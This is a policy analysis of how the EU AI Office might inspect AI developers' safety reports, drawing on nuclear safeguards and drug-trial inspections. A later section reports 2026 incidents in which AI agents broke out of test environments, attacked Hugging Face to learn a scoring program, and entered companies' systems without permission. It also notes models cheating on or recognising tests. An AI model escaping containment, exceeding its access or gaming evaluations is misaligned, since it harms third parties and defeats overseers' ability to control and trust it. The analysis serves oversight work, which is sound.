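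To settle that, the inspectors needed the missing waste. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while each kilogram extracted leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite images showed two likely storage sites. A history on a United Nations website says the images came from the United States. IAEA officials had visited one of the sites in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Earlier images showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, somebody had covered the ground with earth and planted trees.

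North Korea refused further access, saying that the sites were military and objecting to the use of another country's intelligence. In a paper for the 1995 NPT Conference, it gave an innocent explanation for part of the discrepancy, attributing the puzzling waste to an earlier laboratory experiment. This could be true, but North Korea would not allow inspectors to take samples from the two sites, which could have tested it. It also complained in the paper that Blix had demanded a "special inspection" before his inspectors had begun to recalculate. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance.

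Within about three months of receiving North Korea's declaration, the inspectors detected that it was false or incomplete. They never got the access they needed to measure the discrepancy, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It could do some of this under existing agreements, but the rest required new legal powers. In May 1997 its board approved a model agreement for granting those powers, called the Additional Protocol. The IAEA says the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about both declared and undeclared activities.

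A country that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. IAEA's *Strengthening measures* adds that inspectors may take environmental samples beyond the declared locations. These are often wipes from walls and floors, and a laboratory can detect tiny particles of uranium or plutonium on them years after the equipment is gone.

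The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", which they can use to confirm that a place contains nothing undeclared or to resolve a question about the declaration. They must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021), two hours is enough for another building on a site they are already inspecting. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* notes that the notice can be even shorter in exceptional circumstances.

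The IAEA makes these visits selectively because the protocol, quoted in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, forbids it to check the wider declaration "mechanistically or systematically". It uses satellite images, trade data and tips to decide where to look.

No country has to accept the protocol, and the IAEA draws narrower conclusions about those that don't. Hiroshima for Peace reports that, in a count from the pandemic years, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 72 countries. For 45 countries without the protocol, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. A former head of the IAEA's safeguards department argued in a study for the Belfer Center and Carnegie Endowment that inspectors sometimes need more authority than even the protocol gives them.

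### The Commission's own nuclear inspectors

The European Commission has employed nuclear inspectors for decades under the Euratom Treaty of 1957. Article 77 requires the Commission to make sure that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its declared use. Article 81 gives the inspectors access at all times to all places, data and people involved with the material.

If a company refuses to let inspectors in, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. The Commission's sanctions range from a warning to withdrawing the company's nuclear material. In 1990 it placed ANF Lingen, a German fuel manufacturer, under outside administration for four months after the company had exported enriched uranium without declaring it. The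 Court upheld the decision in 1993.

The current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which has applied since July 2025. They bind "any person or undertaking" that sets up or operates a nuclear installation, so the Commission deals directly with companies. They also call for safeguards to be part of a plant's design from an early stage. The IAEA learned to insist on this after arriving too late at older plants. The regulation replaced one from 2005 that, according to the European Commission (2025), had gradually become less effective, mostly because of technological progress and changes in the nuclear sector. Rules for inspecting AI developers would probably become outdated faster than the 2005 regulation did.

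Euratom is a precedent for giving inspectors from Brussels the right to enter a private company's premises and examine its most sensitive equipment. The Commission has that right for nuclear plants but not for general-purpose models. The nuclear case is unusual, though, because the member states negotiated a special treaty under which the Euratom Community legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use. The EU has no such claim on a company's model.

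### How far the comparison holds

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), mostly contract research for OpenAI's policy team, examined verification under three types of nuclear arms control treaty. It found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each type, though weaker earlier systems had failed significantly. It expressed "qualified optimism" that verification could also work for AI development that needs very large amounts of computation, given certain preparations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) compared nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and export controls, and concluded that AI agreements would need robust verification too, possibly with on-site inspections and access to code and data centres.

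Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation researcher, was more doubtful, arguing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that the IAEA may not be the best model for regulating AI. One good reason for doubt is that software is easy to copy. A theft of 8 kg of plutonium reduces the plant's stock by 8 kg, but someone can copy a model's weights without changing the original file or its hash, so an inspector who checks the stock will find nothing missing.

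Risk from AI also has no agreed unit. A kilogram of plutonium is as useful for a bomb now as it was in 1992, whereas developers can get a more capable model from 10^25 FLOP each time they improve their training methods. The Commission's guidelines also allow a 30 per cent margin of error in the FLOP total. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that margin is three times the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk. At the plutonium plant, the measurement error was ten times the quantity inspectors needed to detect.

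The inspectors in North Korea had evidence that no operator could alter. Training leaves only fading traces in a model's weights, and no process like radioactive decay shows when they were made, so a company would have to hash its checkpoints during training.

The nuclear comparison is more encouraging for hardware. Weights are as easy to hide as plutonium, since a model with 2 × 10^11 parameters fits on a pocket-sized drive. But the 10,000 chips that trained it would use more than 10 megawatts of electricity, and their buildings, transformers and cooling equipment show up on satellite images. Inspectors could count the chips as they count fuel assemblies. They could also look for large clusters much as the IAEA looked for waste in North Korea, because in both cases the by-products are harder to hide than the product. A cluster is weaker evidence than a waste tank, though, because the chips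 may have been running models for customers, and unless the company kept its logs, inspectors would have nothing to sample to find out.

Copying also helps inspectors. They can take an exact copy of a training log without disturbing the original, and a hash either matches or doesn't, with no measurement error. But companies fear inspectors because records are so easy to copy, and the history of nuclear inspections is only partly reassuring. The new Euratom regulation requires the Commission to make every effort to protect commercial secrets. U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access* excludes pricing, patent and research data from IAEA visits unless the protocol requires access to them. Yet in 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. Those inspections were run by a separate UN commission, not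 the IAEA, but a company asked to open its systems to foreign officials could reasonably cite them.

The IAEA deals with states, while the AI Office supervises companies. In some ways this makes the AI Office stronger. North Korea could announce that it was leaving the treaty, and the IAEA could only refer the matter to the Security Council. A company that defies the AI Office can escape EU law only by leaving the EU market, and the Commission can fine it in the meantime.

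But a state that accepts inspection also uses its own authority to help the inspectors. When the IAEA wants complementary access to a private site in the United States, the American government notifies the owner in writing and sends representatives with the inspectors, and a court can issue a warrant. No American law gives the AI Office such help with a developer in California. Even the IAEA has limited reach in the United States. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that the agency's conclusions for the United States, China and the three other recognised nuclear-weapon states cover only selected facilities.

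## How drug regulators check trial and factory records

European medicines inspectors regularly examine laboratories in India, where they have no more legal authority than the AI Office has in California. The laboratories let them in because a company can't sell a medicine in the EU without approval, which often depends on a laboratory's data. The inspectors must determine whether a report matches tests that ended years ago. The AI Office faces much the same task with a Model Report.

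### From the application back to the blood sample

Many of the best-documented frauds concern generic medicines. To get a generic approved, a company usually has to show that the product releases the same amount of active substance into the body as the original. A few dozen healthy volunteers take each product on separate occasions, staff draw their blood at set times, and a laboratory measures the drug in each sample. The company then calculates the ratio of generic to original for the average peak level and for the average total exposure. The generic normally passes if the 90 per cent confidence interval for each ratio lies between 80 and 125 per cent. A ratio of 95 per cent would pass with an interval from 88 to 103 but fail with one from 78 to 116.

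An inspector picks one of the measurements in the application and traces it back to the original records. The laboratory instrument should hold an output file for that sample, with an audit trail that automatically logs who created, changed or deleted an entry and when. The freezer log should show when the sample arrived, and the clinic's file should show that the volunteer existed, gave consent and was at the clinic on the day the sample was taken. In a trial with patients, the inspector also checks hospital files for side effects that a doctor noted but the company left out.

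Factory inspectors start from the batch record, which lists every ingredient, step, machine and operator for one batch of a medicine. They compare it with logs that other people or machines produced. If the batch record shows a mixer running at nine o'clock and the cleaning log shows somebody washing it at the same time, one of the two is wrong. Factories must also keep samples of each batch, so inspectors can have a laboratory test the medicine again.

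Keeping samples of tested products also guards against a company testing one product and selling another. In the late 1980s an American firm, Vitarine, won approval for a generic blood-pressure medicine by secretly testing the original medicine instead. Laboratories that run such studies for American approval must now keep samples of what they tested, generally for at least five years. The Code doesn't require providers to keep the models they tested.

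### Rules for the records themselves

American and European drug regulators expect records to be attributable to whoever made them, legible for as long as the law requires, contemporaneous with the work, original (the first recording or a verified copy) and accurate. These requirements are known as ALCOA. Regulators later added others, including completeness, which is the most important one for catching selective reporting.

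A laboratory can mislead an inspector with genuine records if it repeats a failed test until it passes and reports only the pass. In 1993 a federal judge in New Jersey ruled against Barr Laboratories over this practice, which inspectors call "testing into compliance". A manufacturer may disregard a failing result only after an investigation has traced it to a laboratory error. The instrument's audit trail can reveal the extra attempts. An AI company does something very similar if it reports only the most reassuring of several scores, but the Code does not require it to keep a log that would reveal the other scores.

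In the EU, a trial's sponsor must keep the trial's master file for at least 25 years and give the authorities direct access to it on request. American factories must keep production records until at least a year after the batch expires. Since 2012, American law has also treated a drug as adulterated, and so illegal to sell, if the factory's owner delays, limits or refuses an inspection. A manufacturer therefore gains little by keeping inspectors away from a damaging file.

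EU medicines law allows unannounced inspections where necessary, though trial inspectors usually give notice so that the right staff and archived files are available. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally arrives unannounced at American factories. For years it gave foreign factories notice, often several weeks, but in May 2025 it said it would make more surprise visits abroad. A request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act always gives the company until the deadline to prepare.

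### How inspectors found the false data

GVK Biosciences, a contract laboratory in Hyderabad, tested generics for companies that sold them in Europe. Chemistry World reports that French inspectors visited in May 2014. They examined the original heart traces from nine trials and found manipulation in all nine, involving at least ten people, according to Irwin Mitchell's *European Medicines Agency recommends suspension of 79 UK drugs*. GVK's own statement described the fault as duplicate recordings from the check-up that volunteers had when they left the clinic. A summary is unlikely to have revealed this, because it would have shown only that each volunteer's heart was normal.

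The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which advises the Commission on medicines, then reviewed more than 1,000 products tested at the site, counting each form and strength separately. EMA's *GVK Biosciences* reports that in May 2015 the agency recommended suspending about 700 and keeping about 300 for which companies had other data. The Commission made the recommendation binding that July. EMA had no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective.

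GVK BIO called the action "unprecedented and highly disproportional". It pointed out that the heart traces only tracked volunteers' health and had no bearing on whether a generic matched the original. The French agency had also advised against extending its findings to the site's other work, such as the blood analysis. The company had a point about the traces, but if staff had falsified one set of records for at least five years, EMA had little reason to trust the rest.

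Dinesh Thakur, a former manager at Ranbaxy, one of India's largest drug makers, exposed the company's fraud by taking his evidence to the FDA in 2005. In February 2009, the FDA told Ranbaxy that it had submitted "untrue statements of material fact" from its factory at Paonta Sahib, including stability test results (FDA, 2009). These tests show how long a medicine keeps, so a laboratory has to repeat them on the same batch months apart. Ranbaxy later acknowledged that it had run some of them weeks or months after the dates it reported, and others on the same day or within a few days of each other.

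In May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts (Eban, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*, 2013). It paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). Thakur was due $48.6 million of that under American whistleblower law (TradeArabia, *Ranbaxy pleads guilty, to pay $500m settlement*, 2013). EU law protects whistleblowers from retaliation but doesn't entitle them to a share of the fine, so an engineer at an AI company has much less to gain by coming forward.

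Synapse Labs in Pune is the most useful case for the AI Office because a statistical pattern revealed the suspect data, and inspectors did not need to be on site. The Spanish medicines agency inspected the laboratory remotely in 2020 and 2022. EMA's *Assessment report* (2024) describes over 20 studies in which several pairs of volunteers had overlapping profiles of drug levels in their blood over time. A laboratory might copy profiles to make two medicines look alike. A study of 40 volunteers who each take both medicines yields 80 profiles and 3,160 possible pairs, so one close match could be chance, but chance is a poor explanation for several matches per study in more than 20 studies.

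The companies that had used Synapse ran their own software on the data and found overlaps in only two studies. They also suggested that people of the same race, or relatives, might process a drug similarly. EMA answered that such similarities couldn't produce exactly the same blood levels hour after hour. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* reports that about 35 of the more than 400 medicines involved had enough other data to stay on the market or remain under review. The agency recommended suspending or refusing the rest.

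Two other Indian laboratories lost EMA's trust in similar ways. At Panexcell in Mumbai, Austrian and German inspectors found "exceptionally similar" samples from different patients (The Pharma Letter, *EMA recommends suspension of Panexcell-tested meds*). The FDA's 2019 inspection of Synchron in Ahmedabad led to the suspension of about 100 medicines in Europe (The Pharma Letter, *100 generics on hold in Europe while Indian CRO is questioned*).

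### What inspectors miss

Synapse's customers said that several EU countries, Britain and the United States had inspected the company before Spain did and found it compliant. EMA, which has decades of experience and full access to the files, didn't dispute this. It replied that such faults are "either difficult to identify or not possible to detect during an inspection", and that a clean inspection proves little. An AI company will probably cite its own clean inspections one day, and the AI Office could give the same reply.

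Licensed factories can also fall below standards between inspections. After contaminated cough syrup killed children in several countries, the Indian authorities began inspecting plants they considered high-risk. Newsbomb, a Greek news site citing Reuters (2026), reports that about 860 of more than 960 inspections since late 2022 led to action, ranging from production stops to cancelled licences. Because the inspections targeted high-risk plants, the rate for the whole industry is probably lower.

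Remote inspection became common when the pandemic stopped most foreign travel in March 2020. The FDA requested records from factories, using a power Congress had given it in 2012, and toured some factories by video. It still uses both methods to supplement visits. Remote inspection can work well when the evidence is data, as in the Synapse case, because an inspector in Madrid can compare thousands of blood profiles more easily at a desk than in a clinic. But on a video tour, the company decides where to point the camera. At a Wockhardt factory in India in 2013, FDA inspectors found unofficial records for about 75 batches in a waste area, torn in half, which the company would probably not have shown on video.

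Most of an AI company's records are digital, so remote inspection should suit the AI Office better than it suits the FDA. But officials are unlikely to see a deleted folder or an internal chat about a test that went badly, the equivalent of paper records thrown away in a factory's waste area, unless somebody tells them.

### Why an unreliable report is enough

In the Synapse case, EMA's committee wrote that it couldn't "rule out beyond reasonable doubt" that violations had affected the studies. To keep their medicines on sale, the companies had to meet a standard of proof normally applied to prosecutors. The FDA has a similar policy, published in 1991 after the generic drug scandals. An applicant that has tried to subvert a review must restore the agency's confidence in its data before the review can continue. Ranbaxy could withdraw the affected applications or have their validity assessed,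 as FDAnews' *Ranbaxy Compliance Issues Lead FDA to Halt Application Reviews* explains.

The table compares these arrangements with the AI Act's rules for systemic-risk models.

| Feature | Medicines | Systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Decision before sale | The company needs an authorisation | None; the provider only has to submit a Model Report |
| Burden of proof | The company must show that the product works and the data are reliable | The provider must be able to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission must establish a breach to fine it |
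| Format | Applications in the EU, the United States and Japan share a common structure | Standard forms for model documentation and training content; no common format for test results |
| Unreliable data | Grounds for refusal or suspension without proof of harm | Possible fine for misleading answers; no rule that the model must leave the market |
| Refusing inspectors | In the United States, makes the drug illegal to sell | Possible fine |

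The Commission might be able to get closer to the medicines approach than the table suggests. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce risks, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model without one if doing so is "necessary and appropriate". It could argue that a provider with an unreliable Model Report has failed to show that its model is acceptably safe, and should stop selling the model until it can. A court would ask whether a milder measure would be enough, and might well find that new tests would be.

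Approval before sale also gives drug companies a strong reason to produce missing files quickly, because they lose sales while the regulator waits. An AI company, by contrast, earns money from its model while the AI Office waits for an answer. Drug regulators lose this leverage once a medicine is on the market. The first remote inspection of Synapse took place in November 2020, but the Commission's binding decision came only in May 2024, by which time an AI model would probably be obsolete.

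Suspension is also hard on people who depend on the product. EU countries could postpone the Synapse suspensions for up to two years if patients had no good alternative, but the companies had to submit new data within a year. The AI Office would need a similar provision before it withdrew a model that hospitals or tax offices had built into their software.

### An FDA for AI

Some researchers want AI models to require approval, as drugs do. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have a strong motive to comply because they need approval to sell, whereas for large technology companies fines "often amount to a budget line". It also takes up an argument by Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project, that little was known about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. The same might be true of AI. The institute has also collected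 earlier proposals, including one by Markus Anderljung and colleagues to require a licence to deploy the most capable models widely, and possibly to develop them.

Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?*. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist known for his history of the FDA. They point out that the product a regulator would approve is hard to define. A tablet has a fixed composition, but a company can retrain a model, change its system prompt or connect it to new tools every week, and each change could alter what the model can do. They also cite deep uncertainty about the harms and the possibility of risks spreading from one system to others. Once a company has published a model's weights, a regulator can't recall the copies.

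Because the harms are uncertain, nobody has agreed what a model must achieve to pass. Generic drugs must fall within the range from 80 to 125 per cent, but no comparable range exists for how much a model may help with cyberattacks. Under the Code, each company sets its own criteria. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, complains that the White House's order on frontier AI has already created this problem in the United States. By its account, models have been "evaluated, withheld from the market, and re-released" without anyone knowing what made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

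Critics also raise economic objections. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* warns that delaying a leading model could slow progress across the whole economy, and that big firms can afford lawyers and late launches while start-ups and universities can't. The concern about smaller organisations is weaker in Europe, because an approval rule could apply only above the threshold for systemic risk, and few start-ups can pay for that much computation. The concern about slower progress is more serious, but it applies to every month of delay, so it supports making reviews fast more than it supports having no review.

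The objections about changing products and missing criteria are good reasons not to copy drug approval soon, but they aren't reasons to reject drug regulators' inspection methods. An inspector can check whether a company got the score it reported, even without knowing what score would be safe.

### What the AI Office could borrow now

The AI Office could start by tracing results as trial inspectors do. If a Model Report gives a score on 100 tasks, an official could draw 20 task numbers at random and request the records for each under Article 91. The official should be able to trace each result to a transcript, the scoring program's output, an entry in the computing log and a particular version of the model. If the company had altered 10 of the 100 results, a random draw of 20 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. As with replayed training segments, the official should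 choose the numbers only after the company has committed itself to the results by submitting the report.

Officials should check the dates of safety tests as carefully as the scores, since a company could misdate them as Ranbaxy did its stability tests. They could compare the dates with the scheduler's log and the cloud provider's bill. Looking for duplicates, as the Spanish inspectors did, would need more care, because a model can legitimately give the same answer twice when its settings remove randomness.

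Record standards would take longer, but the Commission already has a legal basis for some of them. Article 53(6) of the AI Act allows it to amend Annex XI, which sets out the contents of the technical file, in light of technological developments. Parliament or the Council can block an amendment, but the change doesn't require a new law. The Commission could add a log of every evaluation run, including abandoned and failed ones, with the date, the person responsible and a hash of the model tested. A provider might object that technological developments don't justify this addition, and the Commission could answer that models have recently started to cheat in tests or recognise them.

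The AI Office could also announce in advance how it will treat a provider whose records fail a trace, as the FDA did for drug companies in 1991. For example, it could refuse to accept any result from the same team or testing software as evidence of compliance until an outside evaluator has repeated a sample of the tests. This would be within its powers, since the Act leaves it to the provider to demonstrate compliance. The FDA can stop reviewing a company's applications in the meantime, but the AI Office has no applications to suspend, so the provider could keep selling the model while the evaluator worked.

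## Staff, fines and the first use of the powers

A provider can keep selling its model while the AI Office waits for an answer, so the Office has to use fines to deter providers from withholding answers or giving false ones. About three weeks after its powers took effect, it sent its first formal requests for information. By early December 2026, no model evaluation under Article 92, measure under Article 93 or fine had become public.

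### The August requests

The AI Office probably sent the requests on 24 August, though accounts differ by a few days. That date comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which quotes the title of the letters, and his firm represents providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late for at least some of the requests, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) places on the weekend that began on 29 August. Boursorama also reports that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September. Virkkunen later said only that they went out in August.

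Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. It requested the summary and an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright law. The Commission said it had contacted "more than 30" companies on both subjects combined, so Mondaq may have mistakenly given the total as the figure for the second set.

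On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A month later, she said that all the companies had replied and that the AI Office was still analysing the answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

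Officials and lawyers have described these questions as requests for companies to explain what they do, and have not mentioned any demand for training logs, test transcripts or a list of checkpoints. Starting with explanations is reasonable, because each answer commits the company to an account that officials can later compare with its records. But so far the AI Office has mainly used its new power to collect more statements from the companies it supervises.

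The letters' title, "Simple request for information", misleadingly suggests that companies may ignore them. In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a false answer. The Commission must adopt a formal decision to compel a reply. According to Mondaq, the AI Act has the same two kinds of request for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. For models, however, Article 91 provides for only one kind, and a company can be fined under Article 101 for failing to comply with it.

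A provider that did not reply might argue that the title had misled it, especially as the letter only has to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A large company with its own lawyers would be unlikely to avoid a fine with that argument, though it might get a smaller one. The AI Office could prevent the dispute by leaving "simple" out of the title.

### Questions about the summer's incidents

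In mid-July, agents built on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also entered three organisations' systems without permission during tests.

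Other companies had similar incidents. In September Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares reports that the model had found information online and guessed credentials. Borak also lists Meta among the developers whose models were involved in hacking incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the Office found them insufficient and turned to formal requests. On 6 November it sent both companies a second set of questions. According to DN, it asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The scientific panel had discussed the same problem at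 a special meeting in October.

Euronews called all this an investigation, but ECO reports that Virkkunen spoke of one only as a possible next step when she met Portuguese journalists on 9 November. She said the companies had reported incidents but admitted that the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

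That last remark limits what the November questions can achieve. A company can count only the incidents it has found, and OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach. If one developer reports four incidents after searching a tenth of its transcripts, and another reports nine after searching all of them, the first may well have had more. To interpret the numbers, officials need to know which records each company searched, how it searched them, and which records it had already deleted. They could then ask for a random sample of the transcripts that the company had classed as harmless, and have somebody else read them.

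### Forty people and sixty advisers

Only part of the AI Office does this work. In June 2026 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Other units promote AI in health care, robotics and industry. In October, AFP put the total at around 125 in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, published in The New Indian Express. The two figures may count different kinds of contract, but neither is evidence of rapid growth since the powers took effect.

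MEP Brando Benifei told AFP that staffing was nowhere near enough for the risks. Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the November open letter, has called for 160 staff by 2030. A rough estimate of the workload gives an idea of what the present unit can manage, though its task times are guesses.

If ten providers each released two systemic-risk models a year, there would be 20 models to check. For each one, reading the Model Report, tracing its results to the records and questioning the company might take four people six weeks, or 24 person-weeks. Testing the model properly might take eight people ten weeks, or 80 person-weeks. The total for 20 models would be 2,080 person-weeks. At 44 working weeks a year, that would take about 47 people, slightly more than the whole unit, not counting the staff needed to investigate incidents, replay training segments or draft decisions.

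If officials tested only five of the 20 models, the same work would need 20 people. So a unit of about 40 people can probably read everything it receives and test a few models a year. It could not test every important model, and a single contested case might occupy much of its staff for months.

The AI Office doesn't look badly staffed per company compared with other inspectorates. The chairs who wrote the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to 5 to 15 providers, which would give the unit roughly three to eight people per provider. The European Central Bank has well over a thousand people supervising about 110 large banks, or around ten per bank. The IAEA has fewer than 300 inspectors for about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The US nuclear regulator normally keeps two inspectors permanently at each power plant.

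Britain's AISI has over 100 technical staff and no enforcement duties. The AI Office has to match its testing and also write requests that will stand up in court. The companies it supervises can pay an experienced researcher several times what the Commission pays. Bank supervisors have the same difficulty with salaries, but the European Central Bank can charge banks for the cost of supervision. Very large platforms also pay an annual fee under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act imposes no such fee on model providers, so the EU budget has to pay for any additional inspectors.

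The scientific panel adds expertise but little labour. Its 60 members serve renewable two-year terms and mostly work in universities, according to the European Commission. Their specialities include model testing, cyberattacks, providers' security and measuring computation, and an inspector needs much the same skills. The panel also knows the Code unusually well, because two of its members, Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, helped write the safety chapter.

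Some of the people who know most about testing models work for organisations that test them with the developers' cooperation. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, sits on the panel and runs Apollo Research, which studied covert behaviour in OpenAI's models together with OpenAI. It would be hard to find 60 experts without such ties in so small a field. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, and officials should check them before asking a member to evaluate a particular company's model.

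The Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, is also on the panel. He works on verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as its specification requires, so he should be well placed to judge proposals for checking training runs. Most of those proposals exist only as prototypes.

### Somewhere safe to test

The AI Office can also hire evaluators. Its call for tenders for technical help with AI safety includes a separate lot for testing the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission. Agents are the right thing to test after the summer of 2026, but contractors need somewhere to run the tests. In September the Commission said it was working on its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. The Commission gave no opening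 date and did not name the models it would test there.

Computing costs are not the main obstacle. To replay 3 per cent of the 35-day training run described earlier, officials would need 10,000 chips for about 25 hours, or 250,000 chip-hours. Renting them at €2.50 per chip-hour would cost a little over €600,000. Testing a finished model would normally cost far less.

Securing a test environment for an unfiltered model is harder. It has to keep thieves out and stop the model from escaping, and AISI and several leading developers failed to contain models in 2026. If an agent escaped from a Commission facility and attacked a European hospital, the Commission would have caused the kind of incident its supervision is meant to prevent. Until the facility is ready, officials will probably have to test models on the provider's machines. The provider would then control the set-up and could watch the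 tests unless officials ordered it to switch off the relevant logs.

Before August, the Commission depended on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to a new cyber model, but Anthropic had made no such offer for its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. At the time, AISI was the only public body that had tested Mythos directly. The Commission can now order access to a model on the EU market and fine a provider that refuses, but it has not yet shown that it has a place ready where it can use that access.

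### Tips from customers and employees

The AI Office has so few inspectors that it needs help deciding where to look. It has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Office treats submissions as confidential.

Business customers have a right to complain under Article 89 of the Act, and Mondaq points out that a well-supported complaint can provide the factual basis for a formal request. Customers notice some things that inspectors would miss. A bank that runs the same thousand questions through a model every week would notice if the provider replaced the model without updating the documentation. But customers know nothing about how the provider trained the model, and they may hesitate to accuse a supplier their own product depends on.

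Employees can reveal what nobody outside would notice, such as a test that the company ran six times and reported once. But most engineers who train the largest models work in the United States, where the EU's whistleblower directive can't stop an employer from firing them. California has protected whistleblowers at leading AI developers since January 2026, but its law covers reports within the company and to American authorities. An engineer in San Francisco who reported a problem to EU regulators would take a much greater risk than a colleague in Paris.

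The AI Office could use its reporting page to ask people who submit reports for file names and dates. The Office can put a file name directly into a request under Article 91, whereas it would take weeks to pursue an accusation that a company "hides its risks".

### What a false answer costs

Article 101 caps fines at 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the text published by the European Commission, the same cap applies to breaches of the Act's duties, unanswered requests, misleading replies and refusal of access to a model. The 1 per cent figure that some commentary gives for misleading replies does not apply to model providers under Article 101. It comes from Article 99, which covers false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

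The maximum fine is the same for lying to the AI Office as for breaking the rules, which helps inspectors. In competition law, the maximum is 10 per cent of turnover for joining a cartel and 1 per cent for lying about it, so a guilty company may save money by lying. A model provider that failed to run a required test and then told the AI Office that it had could be fined as much for the lie as for the failure.

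The Commission has punished false answers before. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for telling officials, during its purchase of WhatsApp, that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services, although Facebook staff already knew that this was possible. The Commission found out after WhatsApp announced in 2016 that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts, and few AI companies will publish such evidence against themselves.

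A fine deters only if the company expects to be caught. Take a provider with a turnover of €20 billion. The ceiling is 3 per cent of that, or €600 million. If the provider believes that there is a 10 per cent chance of detection, and that the Commission would impose the maximum, the expected cost of a false answer is

0.10 × €600 million = €60 million

The same company takes in about €55 million a day. If a false answer let it start selling a new model a week earlier, and the model brought in a fifth of its income, the extra week would bring in about €77 million in sales. Only part of that would be profit, and managers also care about their reputation and their freedom to raise money. But the possible gain is worryingly close to the expected cost of a fine, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. A fine of a quarter of the maximum would reduce the expected cost to €15 million.

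The Commission can't raise the maximum fine, so better inspection is its main way to strengthen deterrence. Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 50 per cent would increase the expected fine from €60 million to €300 million. Random checks would achieve much of that effect without officials having to inspect every record.

Because the ceiling depends on the previous year's turnover, it is low relative to current sales for companies that grow quickly. If a company's sales triple in a year, 3 per cent of the earlier figure is only 1 per cent of the current one. The alternative maximum of €15 million applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. It is severe for a small provider, amounting to 30 per cent of annual sales at a turnover of €50 million. Google's parent company took in more than $400 billion in 2025, so its ceiling would exceed $12 billion if the Commission counted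 the whole group's turnover.

Refusing to answer may also cost a company too little. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can charge "periodic penalty payments", which are daily sums that accrue until a company complies. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions these payments and covers how to set them, but doesn't create them. The Commission could send a new request after each refusal and fine the company again, but this would be slower than a daily charge.

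### Losing the European market

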